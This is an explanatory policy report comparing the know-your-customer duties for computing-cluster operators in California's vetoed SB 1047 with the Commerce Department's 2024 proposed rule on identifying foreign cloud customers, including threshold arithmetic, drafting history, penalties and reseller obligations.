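# Know-your-customer rules for AI computing: California's SB 1047 and the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal

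## What were the two proposals, and why ask who rents computing power?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In 2024, two American proposals would have extended them to firms that rent out computing power, because building a very large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous amount of it, which developers often have to get from someone else. One was section 22604 of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later. The other was a rule for cloud companies and their foreign customers, which the US Department of Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024 (the Commerce rule).

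### Training runs and rented machines

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts as it works through data. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed federal rule, defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. An operation is a single arithmetic step on a chip, usually multiplying or adding two numbers. Engineers measure training in total operations (FLOP) and hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s), and SB 1047 used both. Its main test for a "covered model" was training that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Its test for a "computing cluster" included a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that peak, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations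 in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Actual training would take longer because hardware runs well below its theoretical peak.

No single chip comes close to such totals. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the cutting edge at the time, for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming that the chips ran at 34 percent of their peak speed. If anything, that estimate is high, because the same assumptions give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations if the H100's peak is rounded to 10^15 operations per second. Either way, the customer would need tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

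Developers also have to divide the job among the chips, which repeatedly exchange results as the weights change. Slow connections would leave expensive chips idle. With the techniques of 2024, large training runs therefore needed chips in one place with very fast connections between them.

Few developers can build their own data centres, which need land, electricity, cooling and network connections as well as chips. A company that serves many customers can spread the cost, so developers often rent computing power, typically through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets remote processing, storage or networking and runs software of its choice on it. Someone using an ordinary online application, such as web-based email, works with a program the provider has already set up, but an IaaS customer could use the same machines to host a shop, simulate the weather or train a model,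 and the provider need not know which.

The category is far wider than AI. The Commerce rule's definition covers free trials, the use of all or part of a physical computer, and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages near their readers.

### The banking model

US banks' KYC duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress amended in 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act. To identify customers, a bank must collect identifying details when someone opens an account, verify them, and keep a record of what it found. Broader anti-money-laundering law also requires it to report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury.

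*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the requirements that have since been added to this core. Banks assess each customer's risk, examine the riskier ones more closely and monitor accounts over time. They must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control it or own at least a quarter of it. Otherwise, a criminal could satisfy the rules with a shell company's paperwork.

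Know-your-customer rules require a bank to verify the name behind each account, so that the bank can check the name against official lists and an investigator can later trace the money to a person. The bank does not have to know that a customer is a criminal.

Egan and Heim also see a warning in the banking record. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance is also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that fighting financial crime cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

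### The argument for applying it to computing

In October 2023, Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed KYC rules for "compute providers", their term for firms that supply computing power. The US government would require these firms to check any customer whose use reached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the number used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached it. Microsoft, one of the largest providers, had already called for a KYC scheme of its own design.

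Egan and Heim first argued that very few companies can supply a cluster large enough for a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the limit of current capabilities. They named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which have compliance staff and could absorb the cost. A government could therefore monitor AI development through a few suppliers, most of them American, which would identify the relevant developers among their customers.

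Purchases of this size are also difficult to make quietly. Advanced chips were scarce, so a developer had to request thousands of them in advance, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars was usually negotiated with a sales team. The provider probably already checked that such a customer could pay. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has run in total from billing records, without looking at its code or data. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more.

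The last part of the argument is that a provider deals with the developer before the model exists and can cut off access during training. A regulator who waits for a finished model may hear of it only when the developer announces it or something goes wrong. Egan and Heim contrasted this ability to intervene with export controls on chips, which they called blunt by necessity because the government can neither recall a chip nor control its use after it leaves the country. They also saw a gap in those controls, since US law restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers but did not stop the same buyers from renting them through the cloud.

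Heim and colleagues took the idea further in March 2024. They argued that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce rules by withdrawing service. Governments already use private firms this way. Under public regulation, airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers.

Most of this reasoning depends on scale. It is persuasive for a customer that wants 60,000 chips, but much less so for one that wants a small server for an afternoon, which many firms can supply and no sales team will notice. Heim and colleagues therefore kept their proposal separate from the broader identification duty in the Commerce rule. They noted the criticism that this duty would do little against cyber threats while intruding on privacy and making US providers less competitive. A duty to identify customers also does little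 to cover some leading developers, which own their data centres and supply themselves, so both papers would have extended oversight to in-house computing.

### What a name does not reveal

The main doubt about this approach is that a provider can verify who a customer is without knowing what the customer will do with the computing power. A well-known company with valid documents could train a dangerous model by mistake, and a hostile group could hire a respectable intermediary. Egan and Heim conceded that providers can ask customers about their plans but may struggle to verify the answers, since cloud companies promise confidentiality and some sell services designed to prevent the provider from seeing customers' data. Heavy chip use doesn't prove that a customer is training a model either, because running a finished model for millions of users also takes a great deal of computing power.

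The Department of Commerce heard the same objection in 2021, when it asked for comments before issuing the federal proposal. It received 21 comments, and some commenters said any such regulation would be ineffective because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity checks.

The strength of the objection depends on what KYC is expected to do. Identity checks do little to stop bad actors who have money and patience. But the records can show whether a customer is on a sanctions list, give a provider a stated purpose to compare with later use, and give investigators a place to start after an attack. The comparison with banking supports these more modest uses, but it gives little reason to expect that a form and a passport will reveal a customer's plans.

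### The two proposals

State Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. Most of the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), concerned the developers of covered models. Section 22604 instead would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing power to train a covered model and assess whether they intended to do so. These duties applied to American and foreign customers alike. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version, *SB 1047* (2024), called them "know your customer" requirements and noted that the most advanced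 models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed the cloud rule. It drew on two executive orders, one that President Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and one that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The rule would have applied to providers, meaning US persons that offer or resell IaaS, but not to their foreign subsidiaries. The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment. A proposed rule is not binding until the department issues a final one. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

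The Commerce Department's proposed rule combined two duties, one much broader than the other. First, a provider would have had to identify all its foreign IaaS customers and verify their identities, whether or not they trained AI models and however little they bought. To find out which customers were foreign, it would also have had to collect basic details from American ones. Second, a provider would have had to report to the department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

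A student in Lisbon who rented a small server for a personal website would have fallen under the Commerce proposal's first duty, though nobody would have filed a report on her. An American-owned company that rented enough chips in Oregon for the largest training run in the world would have given its details to the provider, but the rule would not have required the provider to verify its identity or report on its model. SB 1047 would have covered the company but not the student, because section 22604 applied to customers based on the size of the computing resources, regardless of nationality.

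A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had suggested something close to the federal structure, with light checks for all cloud customers under the 2021 order and much closer scrutiny above a threshold for frontier models. But they wanted the closer scrutiny to serve domestic safety as well as export control. The two 2024 proposals separated those aims, with the federal one focusing on foreign customers and the Californian one on large-scale training by anyone.

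### Timeline

- **19 January 2021:** Trump signs the executive order that directs Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign IaaS customers.
- **24 September 2021:** Commerce asks for early public comments on how to carry out the order.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs an executive order on AI that adds reports on foreign training runs and identity checks by foreign resellers.
- **29 January 2024:** Commerce publishes the proposed rule.
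- **29 April 2024:** The comment period on the proposed rule closes.
- **29 August 2024:** The California Senate passes the final text of SB 1047, a day after the Assembly.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the 2023 executive order.

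## What would SB 1047 have required of a cluster operator?

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have required a cluster operator to adopt written policies and procedures for any customer using computing power that "would be sufficient to train a covered model". The duties were few and mostly easy to follow, but deciding when they applied would have been harder because the bill did not explain what counted as sufficient.

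### Taking on a customer

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required an operator to find out who a prospective customer was and what business purpose it had for using the cluster. The operator would also have had to record the means and source of payment, which could include a bank, a card or account number, or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. It would have needed the email address and telephone details "used to verify the prospective customer's identity" as well.

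The operator would then have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model on the cluster. The bill prescribed no method, so an operator might have put a question on the order form, looked at the number of chips and the length of the booking, or had its engineers talk to the customer's engineers. Any of these could have counted as an assessment, and a court would have had little basis for deciding whether a form was enough.

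If a customer repeatedly used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to validate the original information and make a fresh assessment before each use. This rule is easy to apply to a customer that books a cluster in the spring for one model and again in the autumn for another. It is harder to apply to a developer that holds the same chips for two years and runs one job after another. The bill did not define a separate "utilization", so that developer might have counted as using the cluster once or several dozen times.

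### Logs, records and the off switch

The operator would have had to keep the Internet Protocol (IP) addresses the customer used to access or administer the cluster, with the date and time of each access or administrative action. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet and often gives a rough location, so the log could show, for example, that a company registered in Delaware was running its cluster from somewhere else.

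The operator would have had to keep its policies and "appropriate records" of what it did under the section for seven years, and give them to California's Attorney General on request. A separate paragraph covered the IP logs and set no retention period. A careful operator would probably have kept the logs for seven years too, but the text could be read as applying that period only to records of the operator's own checks.

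Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control, so that someone could stop a dangerous model by shutting off its hardware. The bill's general definition of a "full shutdown" included only covered models and their derivatives, but the operator's duty referred simply to "models". Under either reading, the operator only needed the capability. Section 22604 did not specify when the operator had to use it or who could order it to. A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model. The bill did not require operators to do the same, although a cloud company would usually know less than the developer about who depended on the model.

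Subdivision (b) would also have required operators to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Operators would not have had to follow that guidance, but one that ignored a well-known standard would have had trouble defending its policies. Subdivision (c) would have allowed operators to set reasonable requirements for customers to avoid collecting personal information that the operators would not otherwise hold. A corporate customer, for instance, could have supplied a company contact instead of a named employee's details.

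### What an operator would not have had to do

Section 22604 would not have required the operator to report a customer to anyone. If a company said it intended to train a covered model, the operator would have kept a record of the answer. The operator would have had no duty to ask whether the company had written the safety protocol that SB 1047 required of developers, or to refuse service if the company had not.

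The bill was also vague about verification. It required the operator to obtain the contact details used to verify a customer's identity, which implies that somebody verifies it, but its only express duty to validate anything applied to returning customers. Read literally, the bill would have let an operator accept a first-time customer's name as given, however large the training run. In practice, a company renting out tens of thousands of chips would check anyway, so the gap may have mattered little for honest operators. But in a dispute, an operator that skipped the check could have argued that it had broken no rule.

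From the banking rules, section 22604 borrowed identification and record-keeping, and left the rest to the operator's judgement or to the Attorney General's curiosity.

The Attorney General would have needed a reason to ask for the records. The bill required developers, but not operators, to hire outside auditors every year. Its whistleblower provisions protected employees who reported a dangerous model or a developer's breach of the safety duties, but did not mention breaches of section 22604. The most likely reason to ask was a filing from the developer, which had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model. The Attorney General could then have asked the cloud company for its own account of the same training run. This would have tested the developer's honesty, but only after training had ended. If the developer filed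 nothing, the Attorney General would not have had this reason to ask.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued an operator under the bill. Section 22606(a)(3) set a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation of section 22604 and up to $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, legal fees and an injunction ordering the operator to comply.

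These penalties are small compared with the contracts involved. A customer that spent $139 million on a training run, a plausible price for the smallest run the bill covered, would have paid the operator nearly 2,800 times the maximum penalty for a first violation. An injunction and the publicity of a lawsuit would have hurt a large cloud company more than the fine.

The bill also contained a much heavier penalty, of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. It covered violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, injury or harm to property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The wording did not limit this penalty to developers, but the case for applying it to operators looks weak, since the legislature wrote a separate paragraph for them with its own amounts and ceiling. An Attorney General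 might still have sought it against an operator whose negligence contributed to a disaster.

### The arithmetic of the trigger

These requirements would have applied only if the operator ran a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, normally more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million.

The smallest cluster covered by the bill would need just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

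The minimum size of a covered cluster depends on the number format used to count operations. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in 2024, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to meet the definition. The chip is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so about 50,000 would have been enough. The bill referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a format. Since it also referred to the "theoretical maximum", the faster figure is probably the right one, which would have brought more data centres within the definition.

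The definition of a cluster depended on its speed, while the definition of a covered model depended on the total computation used to train it. A slower cluster can do the same computation by running longer. A facility with 20,000 H100s falls well short of 10^20 operations per second in either format, but at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak it would perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A customer could have trained a covered model there without triggering the operator's duties under section 22604, though the developer would still have had its own duties under the rest of the bill.

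The cost condition needs a further step. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at peak, and runs at 40 percent of that, does 4 × 10^14 operations each second. Reaching 10^26 therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The bill valued computing power at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, so the run would have cost over $100 million only if that price was above about $1.44 per chip-hour:

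$100 million ÷ 69.4 million chip-hours ≈ $1.44 per chip-hour

In 2024 and 2025, specialist cloud companies mostly advertised H100s at about $2 to $4 an hour. The run costs $139 million at $2 an hour and $278 million at $4. At those prices, any run of 10^26 operations on H100s would have met the cost condition, so whether a run met both conditions depended only on the number of operations.

Faster hardware could have reversed that. If a new chip did two and a half times as much work per hour, the break-even price would rise to $3.60. Rented at $3 an hour, such chips would perform 10^26 operations for about $83 million, and the result would not be a covered model. Training with 8-bit numbers could also raise the break-even price, to $2.88 on an H100, by doubling the work done per hour.

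The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this in June 2024. Its amendments let a state body revise the operations threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. The committee noted that the legislature might have to act if the cost of a 10^26-operation model fell below $100 million. The final bill gave the power to revise the operations threshold to California's Government Operations Agency and indexed the dollar amount to inflation from 2026. Operators would therefore have had to check each year which customers the section covered.

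Operators would also have had to estimate the cost of training themselves. For developers, the bill relied on their own reasonable assessment at the start of training. An operator dealing with a prospective customer would have had no such assessment to consult, and would have known its own price better than the market average.

### When is computing power "sufficient"?

At the same speed and rate of use as before, a company renting 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to train a covered model, and one renting 10,000 chips would need 289 days. If "sufficient" meant only that the rented machines could eventually train such a model, the requirement would have covered almost every serious customer, which the legislature cannot have intended.

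The word could instead have referred to accumulated use. The operator would add up a customer's operations from its billing records and apply the section once the total passed 10^26, much as Egan and Heim had proposed. The bill's wording supports this reading, since the duties arose when a customer "utilizes" the resources. But section 22604 required the operator to collect the information from a "prospective" customer, and a customer who passed the threshold in the ninth month of a contract would no longer be prospective. The bill had no equivalent of the early warnings that Egan and Heim suggested, and it set no date from which to start counting. A customer that only ran a finished model could also have eventually passed 10^26 operations.

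The most workable approach was probably to estimate the computing power from the contract. The operator would multiply the number of chips by each chip's expected speed and the length of the booking, and apply the section if the result exceeded 10^26 operations. This fits the section's terms "prospective" and "would be sufficient", and the operator can do it before training begins. It also matches how large customers buy. It works less well for a customer that renews a series of short contracts, each below the threshold.

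Even this approach needs an assumption about efficiency. An operator that expected its chips to run at full speed would have applied the section to bookings above 28 million chip-hours, while one that assumed 40 percent of full speed would have applied it above 69 million. The bill did not specify which assumption to use. A cautious operator would have chosen the lower threshold, since asking a few more questions takes little effort.

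### The fine-tuning route

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, could also create a new covered model. This applied when a developer fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The minimum cluster, running at 40 percent of peak, could do that many operations in less than nine days. The work would take about 21 million chip-hours, so it would cost more than $10 million at any price above 48 cents per chip-hour.

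This lowered the trigger for operators only if fine-tuning counts as "training" a covered model, and the bill's definition of a developer suggests that it does. The bill defined a developer as someone who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, either by training a model or by fine-tuning an existing one. On that reading, any customer using 3 × 10^25 operations had enough computing power to train a covered model, so the real trigger was less than a third of the headline figure.

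The definition of a covered model, however, distinguished a model "trained" with more than 10^26 operations from one "created by fine-tuning". The lower figure of 3 × 10^25 operations was enough only for a customer that already had a covered model to fine-tune, and in mid-2024 the Assembly committee believed that nobody did. Once such models existed, and especially once a developer published the weights of one, the operator would have had no easy way to know which customers had a copy, so the lower figure would have been safer to use.

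Either way, the section would have missed the fine-tuning that most worried the committee. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the same ratio for a model trained with 10^26 operations gives about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, or roughly one chip-hour. A customer could have stripped a model's safeguards with too little computing power for any operator to notice.

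### How the section changed

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. He meant to create a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology to oversee the most powerful models, according to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024). The version history in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows that the legislature amended the text ten times before passing it. Several of those amendments changed what an operator would have had to do.

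| Version | What the operator had to assess | When it had to check again | Who could obtain its records | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Intent to deploy a covered model | Every year | Frontier Model Division or Attorney General | 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour |
| 5 June | Intent to deploy a covered model | Every year | Frontier Model Division or Attorney General | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training |
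| 3 July | Intent to train a covered model | Before each repeated use | Frontier Model Division or Attorney General | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| Final text | Intent to train a covered model | Before each repeated use | Attorney General | $50,000 |

The June committee amendments changed "deploy" to "train" in the operator's assessment of customers, correcting what looks like a drafting error. In the Senate's April text, the duties applied to customers with enough computing power to train a covered model, but the operator had to assess whether they intended to deploy one. A developer that planned to train its model on the cluster and release it from its own data centre could truthfully have answered no. The amendments left a smaller gap, because the operator no longer had to ask about a customer that wanted to run a finished covered model, even though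 the shutdown duty extended to models in operation.

The April text also listed IP addresses and access times among the details to obtain from a prospective customer, who would not yet have accessed anything. By 5 June the California Legislature had moved these into a separate duty to keep logs. The shutdown capability was originally for use "in the event of an emergency". The committee replaced that phrase with a description of the resources to be shut down, and added the subdivision on guidance.

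For operators, the most useful early change was to the definition of a covered model. The April version had no cost condition, and it included any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations for the same performance, so the threshold would have fallen over time by an amount that no cloud company could calculate. The later definition was also arbitrary, but an operator could apply it using a list of prices and simple arithmetic.

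Until August, the bill also included pricing rules for operators that were largely unrelated to identifying customers. The 3 July version would have required operators to publish a transparent and uniform price schedule for access to the cluster, with exceptions for public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. It would also have prohibited unlawful discrimination and noncompetitive conduct in setting prices. The final bill dropped these rules.

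The August amendments reduced an operator's exposure more than any earlier change. For a model that cost $100 million to train, they cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million under the July formula to $50,000. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division, which left the Attorney General as the only official entitled to the records, and added the subdivision on personal information. But they made enforcement easier in one respect, by removing a limit on injunctions. The July text allowed a court to issue an injunction only over a covered model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to make an operator start collecting the required information before anything had gone wrong.

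In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the August changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi gave much of the credit to the AI developer Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

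### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill, including this section, on 29 September 2024. He mentioned the companies that supply computing power once in his veto message, in the opening summary of the bill, and did not object to their duties. He objected to how the bill selected models, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

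That argument also applies to section 22604, because the operator's duties depended on the same threshold, but it has less force there. A rule for developers can be based on what a model does, while a cloud company deciding which customers to question has little to go on except how much computing power they are buying.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The law protects whistleblowers at large developers, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost condition. It counts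 a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, which SB 1047 had left unclear. It contains nothing like section 22604, so a company that rents out a cluster has duties under SB 53 only if it also develops frontier models.

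## What would the Commerce rule have required of a cloud provider?

The Commerce rule would have placed far heavier duties on a cloud provider than section 22604 would have on a cluster operator, and most of them were unrelated to large customers. A provider would have had to have a written programme for identifying customers, file yearly with the Department of Commerce, police the foreign companies that resold its services, and report foreign customers that were likely to train a very large AI model. These duties came from two presidential orders.

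### Two orders and one emergency

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to counter foreign hacking. Foreign attackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records through the courts. Foreign resellers, which buy computing power from American companies and sell it on, make the attackers harder to trace. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and allowing the department to restrict some foreigners' access.

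Commerce took three years to propose a rule under Trump's 2021 order. Biden left the order in place when he revoked several of Trump's others in 2021, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted that August. Commerce sent a draft rule to the White House for review in August 2023, and the federal government's published agenda for that autumn described the draft as carrying out only the 2021 order. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and the proposal that Commerce published in January 2024 covered both orders.

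Section 4.2(c) of the AI order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring providers to report training runs by foreign customers. Section 4.2(d) gave it 180 days to propose a rule requiring providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Biden also ordered companies developing the most capable models to submit reports, but under a different law, the Defense Production Act.

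The cloud provisions in both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under this 1977 law, once a president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Barack Obama had declared the relevant emergency over cyberattacks in April 2015. When Biden signed the AI order, the White House told Congress that sections 4.2(c) and (d) added record-keeping and reporting duties under the same emergency.

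Commerce based the rule on its power over foreign transactions, so the rule would have affected a provider's American customers mainly by requiring the provider to establish that they were American.

### Identifying a customer

Every provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size, its products and their risks. A US reseller could have adopted the program of the company whose services it sold. The Department of Commerce expected to give providers about a year after a final rule to comply.

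A provider would first have had to work out whether a new customer was a US person. The definition covered US citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. A French engineer working in Seattle would have counted, and so would an American citizen living in Lisbon.

If the customer was a company, the provider would then have had to identify its beneficial owners. A start-up incorporated in Delaware is a US person, but the provider would still have had to verify the identity of a founder who lived in Berlin and held 30 percent of the shares. If five Berlin residents each held 20 percent, none would have met the ownership test, and the provider would have had to ask whether any of them exercised "substantial control". Commerce did not define that phrase and asked the public what it should mean.

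From each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have had to obtain at least:

- a full legal name or, for a business, every name it used
- a street address or principal place of business, and the locations from which the customer would use the service
- for an organisation, the jurisdiction that governed it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
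- an email address and telephone details
- the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

Trump's order had also listed a national identification number. Commerce dropped it after public comments persuaded the department that checking the numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary, but it kept the IP addresses. As in early drafts of SB 1047, the provider was supposed to collect these before the customer had an account to log in to, so in practice it would have had to record them as the customer used the account.

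Commerce was inconsistent about who had to supply this information. It wrote in the preamble, the explanation printed before the rule's text, that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers. But the text required the full list only from foreigners. From everyone else, a provider had to collect whatever its own programme specified for telling Americans and foreigners apart. Only the text would have been binding, so providers could probably have asked their American customers for less.

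It is hard to say how much less the proposed rule would have required for American customers than for foreign ones. The easiest way around the rule was to claim to be American, so the text required "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who made that claim. It exempted an account once the provider had verified, through documents or other checks, that the customer and all its owners were US persons. Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would not have to verify Americans' identities, but on a strict reading of the text, they would have had to do so before an American's account was exempt.

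### Checking the answers

The proposed rule expressly required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. A provider could use documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation, other methods, such as comparing the details with a database, or both. Commerce did not prescribe a method, but the provider had to be able to form a reasonable belief that it knew who each customer was. If a company's identity remained in doubt, the provider's programme had to explain when the provider would seek more information about the people behind the account.

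The programme also had to cover failed checks, including when the provider would refuse to open an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when the provider would close an account it could not verify. A provider might, for example, limit the customer's permissions or monitor the account more closely during the checks. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify customers before opening their accounts, and Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification succeeded. The programme also had to give legitimate customers some means of redress if they failed the checks or if someone else had used their details.

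The provider would have had to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document it relied on, its methods and results, and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would have kept these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with seven years under section 22604. Commerce chose two years so that investigators could obtain the records if they came to suspect an account. The provider would have had to limit access to employees who needed the records and protect them with measures such as encryption. It would also have had to recheck customers' information periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

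Commerce said that letting providers design their own checks would keep costs down, and several companies and groups had asked for this approach in 2021. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the department had set too few standards for a compliant "risk-based" programme and that its definition of IaaS had no coherent scope. These complaints are reasonable from a small hosting company's point of view. It would have had to guess what counted as a reasonable check, without the decades of guidance and enforcement that banks can consult, and would have risked a federal penalty if it guessed wrong.

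### Foreign resellers

Commerce proposed to regulate foreign resellers through their American suppliers, because it cannot easily inspect firms in other countries. A reseller might buy servers in bulk from an American provider and rent them to customers the provider never deals with. If the rule had applied only to direct sales, an attacker could have avoided it by renting from a reseller.

Each provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers had customer identification programmes that met the same standards for checks and record-keeping as its own. It would also have had to keep copies of those programmes and give one to Commerce within ten days of a request. For example, a student in Lisbon who rented a server from a Portuguese reseller would have had to show the reseller her identity documents, under a contract that the American provider was required to impose.

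If a provider had evidence that a reseller had no working programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it would also have had to take steps to close the reseller's account and, where relevant, report the suspected activity to the authorities. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of malicious use.

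The proposal is unclear about when those 30 days start. In the preamble, Commerce counted from when the provider received evidence of a failure, which would leave little time to investigate. The rule's text can also be read as counting from when the provider learns that the reseller has not corrected the failure. The difference is considerable for a provider with a large reseller, because cutting off the reseller also cuts off its innocent customers. Commerce acknowledged that contracts might make termination difficult and asked providers to describe the problems they expected.

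### Reporting to Commerce every year

The Commerce rule would have required every provider to file a certification form, without being asked, when it set up its programme and again every year. A new provider would have had to file one before opening its first account for a foreign customer. Section 22604 would instead have left California's Attorney General to decide when to ask a cluster operator for its records.

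The form would have covered much more than identity checks. A provider would have had to describe its customers in foreign countries, list all its foreign resellers, and give its total number of customers and the number of employees in the business. It would also have had to explain how it detected malicious activity and how it would detect a training run that could produce a large AI model. For each foreign customer it had not verified, it would have had to give the date it opened the account, its plan for completing the checks, and the date it would close the account if they failed. It would have had to file similar forms for its foreign resellers.

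In a yearly filing, the provider would have certified that it had reviewed its programme and updated it for new services and threats. It would also have had to count its failed identity checks and record the outcome of each. Significant changes, such as a merger or a new verification method, would have required a separate notice between filings.

Commerce could use the forms to choose which providers to examine more closely. It could inspect a provider's written programme, require the provider to correct any shortcomings, conduct annual compliance assessments and request an audit. The department also asked whether it should require audits of all providers or approve every programme itself. Approving every programme would have been a large undertaking, because the rule applied to companies of every size.

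### An alternative to identity checks

In 2021, some companies told Commerce that they would rather look for abuse than collect customers' identity documents. The department offered an exemption to providers that set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, if the Secretary of Commerce found that it followed good security practice. The Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding.

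Such a programme centred on "red flags", patterns of activity that suggested malicious use, such as inconsistent identity documents, unusual account activity or a police warning about fraud. The provider would have to look for these signs and respond to them, for instance by contacting the customer or suspending the account. The provider's board, a board committee or a senior manager had to approve the programme. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped investigators and whether it belonged to a consortium that shared information about threats while protecting customers' privacy.

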